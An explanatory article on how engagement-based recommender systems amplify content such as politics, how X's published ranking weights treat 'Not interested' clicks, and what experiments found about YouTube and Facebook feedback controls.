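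In this model, engaging content can be good for people. If a platform adds items that system 2 values, visits become both longer and better. The model includes nothing specific to politics, so it would explain a drift toward political or extreme posts only if those posts were unusually good at triggering system 1 compared with their value to the user. The ratings that Milli and colleagues collected are consistent with this, but the researchers didn't measure impulsive viewing. People might also reject a post in a survey for other reasons, such as wanting to seem less partisan than they are.

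### How a small advantage grows

An engagement advantage can also feed on itself. Suppose that political posts start at 10 percent of a feed and draw 1.3 times as much engagement as other posts. Each time the recommender updates, it multiplies the odds of a political post by 1.3. The odds are the political share divided by the share of everything else, so they start at 10/90, or about 0.11. After n rounds they are

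odds = (10/90) × 1.3ⁿ

and the political share is odds/(1 + odds). It reaches about 29 percent after five rounds and 61 percent after ten.

Now suppose the user clicks "Not interested" after the fifth round and the click halves the odds. The table compares this with doing nothing and with a correction that removes the engagement advantage from then on.

| Round | No correction | Odds halved once after round 5 | Advantage removed after round 5 |
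|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 29% | 17% | 29% |
| 8 | 48% | 31% | 29% |
| 10 | 61% | 43% | 29% |
| 15 | 85% | 74% | 29% |

The click immediately cuts the political share from 29 to 17 percent. But the odds still grow by a factor of 1.3 per round, so the click only delays the growth by log 2/log 1.3, or about 2.6 rounds. By round eight, the feed is more political than it was just before the click. The user might conclude that the button does nothing, although the feed would be far more political without it. Removing the advantage has no visible effect at first, but by round eight it produces a less political feed than the click does.

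The calculation leaves out several things that could limit a topic's growth. People may tire of a subject as they see more of it, which would reduce the 1.3. A diversity rule could cap the topic's share, and the recommender may reserve places for unfamiliar material. Other subjects may have advantages of their own, and suitable posts may run out. Because the formula includes none of these limits, politics would eventually fill almost the whole feed. In Pecher and colleagues' TikTok audit, by contrast, politics levelled off even for accounts that showed no other interest. The length of a round and the size of the advantage are also invented, so the example can't predict how quickly a real feed would change.

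Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analyse a more realistic loop in which the user changes too. Their recommender describes the user and each item by lists of numbers, u and x. An item's score is

s = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

and its chance of being the next recommendation is proportional to exp(βs). When β is large, the recommender shows almost nothing but the items with the highest scores. When it is small, the recommender explores more. After each reaction, it adjusts u to predict the user better.

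The crucial assumption is that a user is slightly more likely to react well to an item than the recommender predicts if the item's score is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative. Kalimeris and colleagues call this gap "drift". It represents people warming to things they are already inclined to like, and it fades once they have a firm opinion.

They then show that, under a mild condition on the variety of items, the process can settle only at u = 0, where the recommender attributes no preferences to the user. From any other starting point, the expected update always increases the overall size of u. If the features of the items are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. The user comes to like the favoured items more and the others less. The paper calls this preference amplification.

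This result depends heavily on the assumed drift. Without it, the recommender's predictions would be right on average, so the expected update would be zero and the scores wouldn't grow. The proof doesn't show how fast the scores grow. Facebook (2021), where three of the four researchers worked, says in its summary that amplification occurs "for certain user behaviors".

In simulations, the team made one kind of item rare and gave the user an initial taste for it. The user's chance of being shown one kept rising, even when such items made up only 0.1 percent of the catalogue. Items that were more ordinary but similar to the user's tastes acted as a bridge to the rare ones. This could explain how someone ends up with fringe political videos after watching mainstream ones, but only if they already lean toward the fringe material and exposure strengthens that taste.

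Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They identified users whose recommended videos averaged more than 25 percent borderline nudity over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. They left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, users in the first group saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent.

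So the unaltered ranking had been showing these people more of some content than was good even for engagement. The penalty also applied to every later ranking decision, unlike the single click in the worked example. But the experiment doesn't show that a feedback loop caused the excess, and people may respond differently to political content than to nudity.

### Users don't accept everything they are offered

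Feedback loops look most dangerous when the user follows every recommendation. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, begins with the conflicting evidence behind the YouTube dispute. Chains of recommendations lead to extreme content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach it in other ways, such as through links on other websites.

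*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* simulates users with tastes of their own. The recommender suggests items that similar users have consumed, and each user picks from a short list according to how much they value each item. In the simulation, the more extreme a topic is, the fewer users value it. Blindly following the recommendations still leads to niche material. But most of the simulated users pass it over when they have a choice, and because the recommender learns from their choices, it can show extreme content less often over time.

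The type of recommender matters too. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares several standard methods on films and fan fiction that carry content warnings, such as for gore or pornography, and measures whether they recommend more of this material than a person's history contains. For films, recommending the most popular titles increased it most, while one personalised method recommended less of it than people had chosen for themselves. For fan fiction, random recommendations increased it most. These results show that personalisation doesn't automatically push people toward sensitive material. However, they describe single batches of 100 recommendations, so they can't rule out a slow loop of the kind Kalimeris and colleagues describe.

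Both findings weaken the case for a general pull toward extremes, but they are less reassuring about people who already have a taste for extreme content or can't resist watching it. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation, people choose what they value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users sometimes choose things they don't value, and a recommender that learned from their choices would keep offering the items that trigger system 1.

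### What creators learn to post

A recommender can only rank what people post. If angry posts reach a bigger audience, creators who want an audience have a reason to write angry posts. As they do, the pool of posts available to rank changes for everyone. A user's feed could then become more hostile even if their own behaviour and the recommender's estimate of their tastes stayed the same, and clicking "Not interested" would not change what other people write.

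There is good evidence that hostility attracts engagement. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* analyses 6,135 tweets in which US senators responded to political opponents. Tweets that dismissed the opponent received more likes and retweets than those that engaged constructively. But when the researchers showed such tweets to 856 American adults, the participants, if anything, preferred the constructive ones, so a senator who judged public opinion by retweets would misjudge it.

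A larger analysis covered nearly three million Facebook and Twitter posts by news organisations and members of Congress. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media*, people shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. The original paper, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, cautions that this is a correlation and that it is unclear how much the ranking contributes. People might share such posts just as often from a chronological feed.

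These studies show what creators gain by being hostile, but not how many of them change their posts as a result. Milli and colleagues point out that such changes could cause their audit to underestimate the effect of ranking. If people have learned to write angrier posts because of ranking, those posts also appear in the chronological feeds used as the baseline. Both feeds could become angrier over the years while the gap between them stayed the same.

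A chronological feed rewards accounts for posting constantly. Ranking can remove that incentive to flood people's feeds, but it can also take away much of their news. In the audit's chronological feeds, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times, more than any other account. In the ranked feeds it appeared only 14 times, while Elon Musk's appearances rose from 151 to 1,387. News outlets in general lost the most exposure, which Milli and colleagues attribute to how often they post.

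Platforms sometimes penalise the tactics that their ranking encourages, such as engagement bait, which means posts that openly ask for likes, shares or comments. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* reports that smoking cessation posts with engagement bait reached significantly fewer of a page's fans. Facebook made no exception for their useful purpose, so such a penalty can reduce a manipulative tactic but also hurt content most people would want to keep.

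### Can recommendations change what people want?

Recommendations might also change the preferences they are supposed to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender trained to do well over a long period has an incentive to change users' tastes. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, it can score better by moving people toward them.

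Suppose a recommender can show someone either of two feeds, each with 100 videos a week. The person watches 40 videos a week from a varied feed. From a feed full of political outrage, they watch only 30 a week for the first two weeks, but then they develop a taste for it and watch 60. A recommender trained to maximise next week's viewing would choose the varied feed. One trained to maximise total viewing over ten weeks would choose the outrage feed, because it yields 540 views while the varied feed yields 400. Nobody has to intend this outcome, because training favours whatever produces the highest total.

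*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2021) warns that training recommenders only on immediate reactions may not solve the problem, because these short-sighted systems can also cause unwanted shifts in preferences. The loop described by Kalimeris and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their recommender never plans ahead, but it keeps showing people what they already like a little, and the researchers assume that people come to like it more as a result. The 2021 paper instead proposes that designers estimate the shifts a recommender would cause before they release it, and penalise those that seem harmful.

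There is very little evidence that any of this happens on real platforms. When someone starts watching more political videos, the recommender may have changed their taste, or it may have detected a taste they already had. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure what people want, randomly assign them to different feeds, and measure again later. Facebook's experiment with borderline videos measured only viewing and interactions.

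The closest evidence concerns political attitudes rather than appetite for political posts. Participants in the Twitter audit, who answered right after reading each post, said that posts from the ranked feed made them feel worse about the opposing side than chronological posts did, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues contrast this with experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), who found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. The reaction measured in the audit could therefore be real but short-lived.

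### What holds these mechanisms back

Engagement contains information about what people want. Users in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, and Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. The problem lies more with particular signals, such as angry replies, and with treating every reaction as approval. Platforms can weight these signals differently and give weight to negative reactions.

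Platforms can also ask people directly. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts discussed practice at seven major platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms survey users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers and use those predictions in ranking. But survey answers, like clicks on "Show less", are rare, so engagement remains the dominant factor.

Platforms that sell advertising have a reason to keep ranking by engagement if a more satisfying feed would shorten visits. But limiting borderline or hostile content doesn't always reduce engagement. Facebook's reduction of borderline videos increased interaction. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which ranking hostile political posts lower on Twitter didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

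How well such measures work depends on where they act in the loop. In the worked example, a diversity rule that capped politics at 30 percent of the feed would stop the growth in the sixth round, but the user would still see three times as much politics as at the start. A quality penalty that cut every round's growth factor by 30 percent, from 1.3 to 0.91, would shrink politics from 10 percent of the feed to about 4 percent after ten rounds, even though political posts still drew more engagement than the rest.

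## What happens to a "not interested" click inside the ranking system?

X's ranking model predicts how likely a person is to reject each new post, and that prediction lowers the post's score. A political post can still reach the top of the feed if the model's other predictions raise its score enough. X's published code contains no fixed rule like the one in the worked example of a growing feed, where one "Not interested" click halves the odds of a political post.

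X released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 and a major update on 15 May, according to a walkthrough by the blogger nisalrenuja (2026). It added the numerical weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. Twitter had published an older version of the code in 2023.

### From one click to later predictions

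X's ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. For each candidate post, Phoenix uses the viewer's engagement history to estimate the probability of various reactions. X lists 15 of them for the May version. Eleven are forms of engagement, such as liking, replying or looking at a post for a while, and four are rejections: clicking "Not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August the number of predictions had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code.

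X then combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as Instagram's value model does. The four rejections have negative weights, so a post scores lower if the model predicts that this viewer will reject it.

When someone clicks "Not interested" on a clip of two politicians shouting at each other, the click can affect other posts if it enters the history that Phoenix takes as input, or if X uses it as a training example. X says the model learns what is relevant from users' engagement sequences, but the only examples it gives are positive, such as likes, replies and shares. The sequences probably include rejections too, since a model that predicts rejections has to learn from past ones.

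How long a click stays in the history is also unclear. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* says the January version analysed the last 128 posts a user had engaged with. If "not interested" clicks count towards the 128 along with likes and views, a few days of heavy use could push an old one out. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the model also keeps a lasting description of each user, which might preserve some of the click's effect. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, says X hasn't published how it builds the action history.

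According to Antipov, X does explain one condition: a rejection counts for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. Rejecting a political post opened from a link in a group chat therefore shouldn't change the feed. Antipov also reports that, according to comments in X's code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. One person's click can therefore slightly change what those people see, and their clicks can change that person's feed.

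### Filters remove posts, and predictions only lower them

Before scoring anything, X removes posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, posts that contain muted words, and posts the viewer has already seen, so high predicted engagement cannot bring them back.

X lists no such filter for "Not interested". The rejected post shouldn't return, because the viewer has already seen it, but the same author's next post on the same subject remains eligible. The table shows the main weights in the August release and what the filters do after a user actually takes the action.

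| Reaction | Weight on its predicted probability | Filter after the user does it |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | None |
| Repost | 1 | None |
| Reply | 5 | None |
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 | None |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | None listed for later posts |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | Removes the author's posts |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | Removes the author's posts |
| Reporting the post | −234 | None listed for later posts |

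Blocking is much more effective than clicking "Not interested" for getting rid of one account, because once a person blocks it, the filter removes all its posts and their ranking weights no longer matter. Social Media Today notes with some surprise that a block carries a smaller penalty than a "Not interested" click, but these penalties are weights on the predicted chance of each action. A post loses fewer points for a 1 percent chance of a block than for a 1 percent chance of a "Not interested" click.

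X also has filters that do not depend on the viewer's clicks. It attaches safety labels to posts for problems such as spam, incitement to hatred or violent speech. Antipov explains that X stops recommending some labelled posts to strangers but leaves them visible to the author's followers.

### Which published weights are genuine

The weights most often quoted before August came from the 2023 release, but even then they weren't in the ranking code. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* traces them to a readme file that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

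The early 2026 code named the weights but gave no values. A copy of the scoring function in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* multiplies the "Not interested" prediction by NOT_INTERESTED_WEIGHT, a constant with no number given. Any guide that gives figures for the January or May code must have taken them from elsewhere. The values −74 and −369 are from 2023, and other figures may be teaching examples. Guesses about the relative size of the weights could also be wrong. The skills.sh guide calls a like "high value engagement", but in August the like turned out to have one of the smallest positive weights.

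The August figures come from X. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release includes the parameters used to weight different signals. Slashdot commenters objected that outsiders can't check whether X runs this code. Even if X ran it in August, the values may have changed since. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned in 2023 that platforms often change their weights, and Twitter had already updated the file once by then.

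The penalty for "Not interested" fell from 74 in 2023 to 43.2 in 2026. The weights now multiply the predictions of a different model, so the drop doesn't show that clicking has become less effective. That model may also have learned patterns that can't be seen in the weights. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a researcher argues that a system trained on reactions can learn, without anyone writing a rule for it, that anger keeps people on the platform.

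Many users quickly misread the August release, claiming that one report cancels out 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a comment the next day to explain that the formula uses the probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

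### How much predicted rejection a post can survive

To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and "Not interested" −70. Post A is a political argument that the viewer may want to answer, and post B is a pleasant holiday photo.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.21 |
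| Post B | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.014 = 0.136 |

The model thinks the viewer is ten times as likely to reject A as B, and half as likely to like it. A still comes first because of the replies. If its chance of rejection is p, A stays ahead as long as

0.35 − 70p > 0.136

which holds until p passes about 0.31 percent. A click on a similar post therefore has to raise the prediction by about half before the order changes. If it raises it from 0.2 to only 0.3 percent, the system has registered the click and the viewer sees no difference at all.

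The result also depends on the other posts available. If the best alternative scored only 0.05, A would keep its place until its predicted rejection reached 0.43 percent. If the viewer kept arguing under political posts and the predicted chance of a reply rose from 3 to 5 percent, A would stay ahead of B until rejection reached 0.59 percent, so the viewer could click "Not interested" fairly often and still get the post.

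With X's August weights for the same three reactions, the threshold is slightly lower, about 0.25 percent. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If that applied to A and not to B, A would stay ahead until its predicted rejection passed 1.3 percent. Political posts from a friend the user regularly argues with could therefore be among the hardest to push down with this button.

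*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that once a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X's code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts. With the August weights, A would fall into this band at about 0.41 percent. X selects only 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35, so a post in this band has little chance of appearing. A modest change in the prediction can therefore have no visible effect, while a somewhat larger one can make the post practically disappear.

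### Two earlier ways to use a rejection

Twitter's 2023 code also contained a direct rule for clicks. According to ernests, in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, negative feedback on a post multiplied the scores of all posts by that author by 0.2 for that viewer. The penalty then faded steadily over 140 days. After d days, the multiplier was

m = 0.2 + 0.8 × d/140

In the example, the rule would cut A's score from 0.21 to 0.042 on the first day. Seventy days later the score would be 0.126, still below B's 0.136, and about eight days after that A would rank first again. The viewer would see a rejected author return after about eleven weeks, even though the button had worked as designed. ernests describes the rule as removing an author for five months, but this overstates its effect, because a post with a high enough score could get through much earlier.

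This rule gave a click a fixed effect, which applied to the author but not to other people's posts on the same subject. The scorers that X lists for the May 2026 version don't include the rule, and X says it has removed "most heuristics" in favour of what Phoenix learns. Under the newer approach, a click could in principle reduce how many posts a user sees on a whole subject, but nobody can tell from the code how broad the effect will be or how long it will last.

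YouTube's researchers had tried to make rejections count at an earlier stage. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023), by Wang, Halpern and colleagues, describes work on a model that retrieves candidates by predicting the next item from a person's recent history. Such models usually learn only from items that people responded to well. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for suggesting a rejected video, but treats that video much like the millions the person never saw.

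Wang and colleagues added a penalty for assigning a high probability to something the user had rejected. In its basic form, the penalty for a rejected item with probability p is

−log(1 − p)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives the item a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gives a probability of 0.01. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the probability, and because the model represents similar videos in similar ways, their probabilities should tend to fall too. The team included both explicit rejections and implicit negative signals.

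They reported that the method worked in live experiments on a large commercial recommender. They also simulated what the model would recommend if the same user had taken a different action, and found that the new version responded more strongly to negative feedback. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a click. The work is three years old, and the live system may have changed considerably. Researchers are still building on the problem, and *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) and *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) both cite the work.

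The stage matters because a ranking model can only rank the posts it receives. X retrieves posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by their similarity to what the viewer has engaged with, and its description of this step doesn't mention a penalty for material the viewer has rejected. If there is none, someone who has watched a lot of politics will keep being sent political posts, and the ranking model will have to rank each one lower separately.

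### Why other signals can outweigh a click

The large negative weights make up for the rarity of rejections in the formula, but rare actions are probably also harder to predict. Three or four rejections from one person give the model little data for predicting whether a new post resembles the rejected ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute analysis described the high weight in 2023 as good news, since it meant that users could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the recommender what they didn't want. But a high weight helps only if the model identifies the next unwanted post as similar to those the user rejected.

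A "not interested" click on a video of shouting politicians may not reduce political content, because the click doesn't include a reason. If the model connects the click mainly with loud videos, calm political interviews will keep coming. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* says that "Hide," a similar button on its text-based platform Threads, removes the post and helps limit similar content, but it doesn't define "similar." We can only infer how any of these models uses a particular click.

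The time someone spends watching a post before clicking "Not interested" can also count in the post's favour. X's formula gives each expected second of viewing a weight of 0.004. Taken at face value, an expected 30 seconds adds 0.12 to a post's score, enough to cancel a 0.28 percent chance of "Not interested". *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions against treating such sums as exchange rates, because the model may rescale its predictions first. The weights are documented, but it is an inference that watching a political clip for half a minute and then rejecting it trains the model to predict both long viewing, which raises a post's score, and rejection, which lowers it. TikTok hasn't published comparable weights, but Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes its recommender as relying heavily on watch time and other implicit signals, so the same conflict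 could arise there.

Similar posts can also arrive from other accounts. X's rules for variety mostly concern authors. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent, and no post keeps less than 25 percent. Under this rule, ten political posts by ten different people all keep their full scores. X also rearranges the top candidates to avoid too many similar posts and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which should help a little. But it sometimes lifts a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place in the feed to give it an audience. These rules are all in the code, but whether they let through more political posts than they stop depends on the candidate posts.

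Finally, a click may take a few minutes to affect the feed. X stores up to 750 scored candidate posts for 180 seconds, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that a refresh within that time can reuse the old scores without running the model again. Someone who clicks "Not interested" on three political posts and refreshes straight away may get posts that the model scored before the first click.

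## Do the feedback buttons reduce unwanted content?

Two experiments tested YouTube's "Not interested" button by comparing accounts that sent feedback with accounts that didn't. In one, clicking the button prevented about 11 percent of unwanted recommendations. In the other, it removed 88 percent. Both teams finished collecting data in 2022, so neither result shows how well the button works today.

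### What happened when volunteers rejected videos

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" click, a "Don't recommend channel" click or a request to remove the video from the watch history, depending on the group. The fifth group's button sent nothing and served as a placebo. The sixth group had no button.

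The placebo group shows what YouTube would have recommended anyway to people who had just tried to reject a video. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people and almost 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of these people rejected any videos, about five each.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. It called a recommendation bad if the two videos were too similar, for example because they shared a subject or expressed similar political or social opinions. Twenty-four research assistants at the University of Exeter labelled 44,434 of these pairs. In one of Mozilla's examples, a person rejected a Tucker Carlson clip about Justin Trudeau and later got a Carlson clip about transgender people. Someone who dislikes Carlson would call that a failure, but someone who was just tired of Canadian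 politics might not.

A model trained on these labels then estimated how common bad recommendations were across all the pairs. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a rate of about 2.3 percent in the placebo group, or 23 of the next 1,000 recommendations for any one rejected video. If a person had rejected five unrelated videos, up to 115 of the next 1,000 could resemble one of them.

The model wasn't accurate enough to detect small differences between the buttons, so Mozilla compared them using the labelled pairs. Mozilla had chosen most of these pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, and 22 percent of them were bad. The percentages in the table come from the study's summary page, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* The last column applies them to the 23 bad recommendations per 1,000, which assumes the buttons work as well on unlabelled pairs as on labelled ones.

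| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | – | 23 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 20 |
| Dislike | 12% | 20 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 16 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 13 |

Hardly anyone would notice a drop from 23 to 20. This may be why more than a third of the people in Mozilla's separate survey felt that the controls did nothing, a result reported in DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective*.

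"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest button to check because people would expect it to stop all recommendations from a channel. In the placebo group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button cut this to about 0.1 percent. The pattern was the same when Mozilla looked only at the first week. Some people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case. The button also reduced recommendations of similar videos from other channels more than any other control did. People who see fewer videos from one channel may click on fewer videos of that kind, which could lower YouTube's estimate of their interest in the subject.

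Mozilla illustrates the problem with a viewer who removed a video about a grandmother's cookie-dough diet from their history but kept seeing similar medical stories for three months. Across the experiment, however, bad recommendations became rarer as time passed after a rejection. The effect of feedback didn't change significantly, whether the recommendation came within a week, within four weeks or later.

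### What YouTube says the buttons are for

YouTube objected to Mozilla's definition of similar videos. Elena Hernandez, a YouTube spokesperson, said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to Mezha.Media's summary of a report in The Verge. She said "Not interested" removes a particular video and "Don't recommend channel" stops recommendations of a channel.

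By that standard, another video on a rejected subject doesn't count as a failure. But the reply doesn't explain why videos from rejected channels still appeared. YouTube's help page is also less specific than its spokesperson. It says both kinds of feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations", which could easily lead someone to expect an effect on more than one video.

Tubefilter (2022) points out that people who install such an extension may not be typical users, and that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's Chrome. Because the volunteers were randomly assigned, their attitudes can't explain the differences between the groups, though other users might get different results. A more serious problem is that everyone could still use YouTube's own buttons. If people in the placebo group did so, they were sending real feedback, and the experiment would underestimate its effect.

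### What happened when scripts rejected videos

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) avoided this problem by using scripted accounts. Over five days in August 2022, they ran 139 accounts, each assigned to one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the US political left or the US political right. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, each for up to 30 minutes. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11 percent to 20–37 percent.

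Each account then repeated one strategy 40 times. The "Not interested" accounts loaded the homepage, clicked the button on the first video from a channel on their topic, and refreshed the page. If they found no such video, they just refreshed. A control group only refreshed the page each time. The table shows how the topic's share of the homepage changed during this phase, averaged over the four topics.

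| Strategy | Average change | Topics with a significant reduction |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Dislike videos watched earlier | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refresh | +32% | None |

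After the "Not interested" clicks, the topic took up an average of 3.5 percent of the homepage, compared with 34 percent for the accounts that only refreshed. The effect was clearly large, but the 88 percent figure is uncertain because there were only about 50 recommendations for each combination of strategy and topic. Five accounts tested each combination, and Liu and colleagues recorded only the top ten recommendations per page. The political left was the hardest topic to remove with this button, falling from 28 to 10 percent, while the alt-right fell from 18 percent to zero.

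"Not interested" also worked on channels that the accounts had never rejected. "Don't recommend channel" was much narrower, almost completely removing the rejected channels but leaving other channels on the same topic to fill 16 to 24 percent of the homepage. Hernandez's description of "Not interested" as a way to remove one video therefore understates the effect of repeated clicks in this test.

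None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Each account opened the same video on its topic for every measurement. An earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues (2021) found fewer conspiracy videos among these recommendations after accounts had watched debunking videos, but it took the first measurement beside a video promoting the conspiracy theory and the second beside one debunking it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the video on screen probably affects these recommendations more than the account's earlier activity does. Someone who opens a political video can therefore expect more politics beside it, even after clearing political videos from their homepage.

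### How 11 percent and 88 percent can both be right

Liu and colleagues' 88 percent applies only to the homepage, while Mozilla's 11 percent also includes the recommendations beside a playing video. Both studies found that feedback had less effect there. If we weight the two places equally in Liu and colleagues' results, "Not interested" reduced the topic's average share from about 29 to 17 percent, a drop of 41 percent. The choice of page alone could therefore explain much of the gap between the studies.

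The scripts also clicked far more often in relation to what they watched. They had up to 40 chances to reject a topic after watching 40 videos about it. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, which didn't have to be on the same subject, and they may have watched hundreds of others over several months. To see how much repetition could matter, suppose that each click removes 11 percent of the similar videos that remain. After n clicks, the share left is

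0.89ⁿ

| Clicks on the same topic | Similar videos removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 18 | 88% |
| 40 | 99% |

If every click had only the small effect that Mozilla's figure suggests, 18 clicks would be enough to reach Liu and colleagues' result. This is only an illustration, because Mozilla's figure isn't exactly the effect of one click (some people may have rejected several similar videos), and later clicks may do more or less than earlier ones. Neither team tested how the effect grows with the number of clicks.

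People also behave less consistently than scripts. The "Not interested" accounts watched nothing while they were rejecting a topic, so no viewing time counted against their clicks. A volunteer could reject a political video in the morning and watch a similar one in the evening. The scripted accounts had also only just acquired their interests, and a typical run took less than six hours. A topic that someone has watched for years may be harder to remove.

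The two teams measured similarity differently as well. Mozilla's assistants compared each recommendation with one rejected video. Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels, so a music video on an alt-right channel would count as alt-right content. It isn't clear which definition makes the buttons look more effective.

These differences may also explain why the order of the buttons changed. In Mozilla's experiment, "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective control and "Not interested" the least. One click on the channel button can block a source of many unwanted videos, so it can be useful to someone who rarely gives feedback. One "Not interested" click gives the recommender much less information, but after dozens of clicks it may detect what the rejected videos have in common. If so, the channel button suits someone who is tired of one commentator, but someone tired of politics in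 general would be better served by repeated "Not interested" clicks.

### Does it help to name the topic?

The recommender might have to guess less if people could name the topic they want to avoid. Facebook lets people do this for ads by choosing to "See less" of a topic. Facebook says they will then get fewer ads about the topic and advertisers won't be able to target them based on an interest in it, but some related ads may still appear.

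*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested the "See less" control with 201 Facebook users in early 2024. The researchers assigned each person one of two topics on which unwanted ads can be distressing, parenting or body weight control. A randomly chosen group then marked "See less" for their topic, 46 people for parenting and 28 for weight control. Participants shared 3,868 ads from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart. The researchers scored each ad 1 if it was about the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 if it wasn't. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

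| Topic and group | Before | Just after the change | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no change | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Ads about weight control increased even for people who had asked to see fewer of them. One likely reason is that the researchers asked participants who had received no related ads to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which gave Facebook new evidence of interest. The researchers did this to imitate people who keep browsing a subject after opting out of its ads.

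Castleman and Korolova found no statistically significant difference between the groups' changes over time, and they call the control ineffective. However, in the last round, the "See less" groups received 27 percent less parenting advertising and 29 percent less weight-control advertising than the groups that changed nothing. Those differences could be due to chance, but with at most 22 ads per person, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Either way, the control fell well short of removing the topics.

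After people marked "See less" for parenting, related ads rose from 15.5 to 18.3 percent for women aged 25 to 45, the group the researchers expected Facebook to associate most closely with the subject, but fell from 18.7 to 4.1 percent for everyone else. The difference between the groups was significant at the study's lenient 10 percent level, but there was no such difference for weight control. If the parenting result holds up, the control may work worst for the people Facebook considers most interested.

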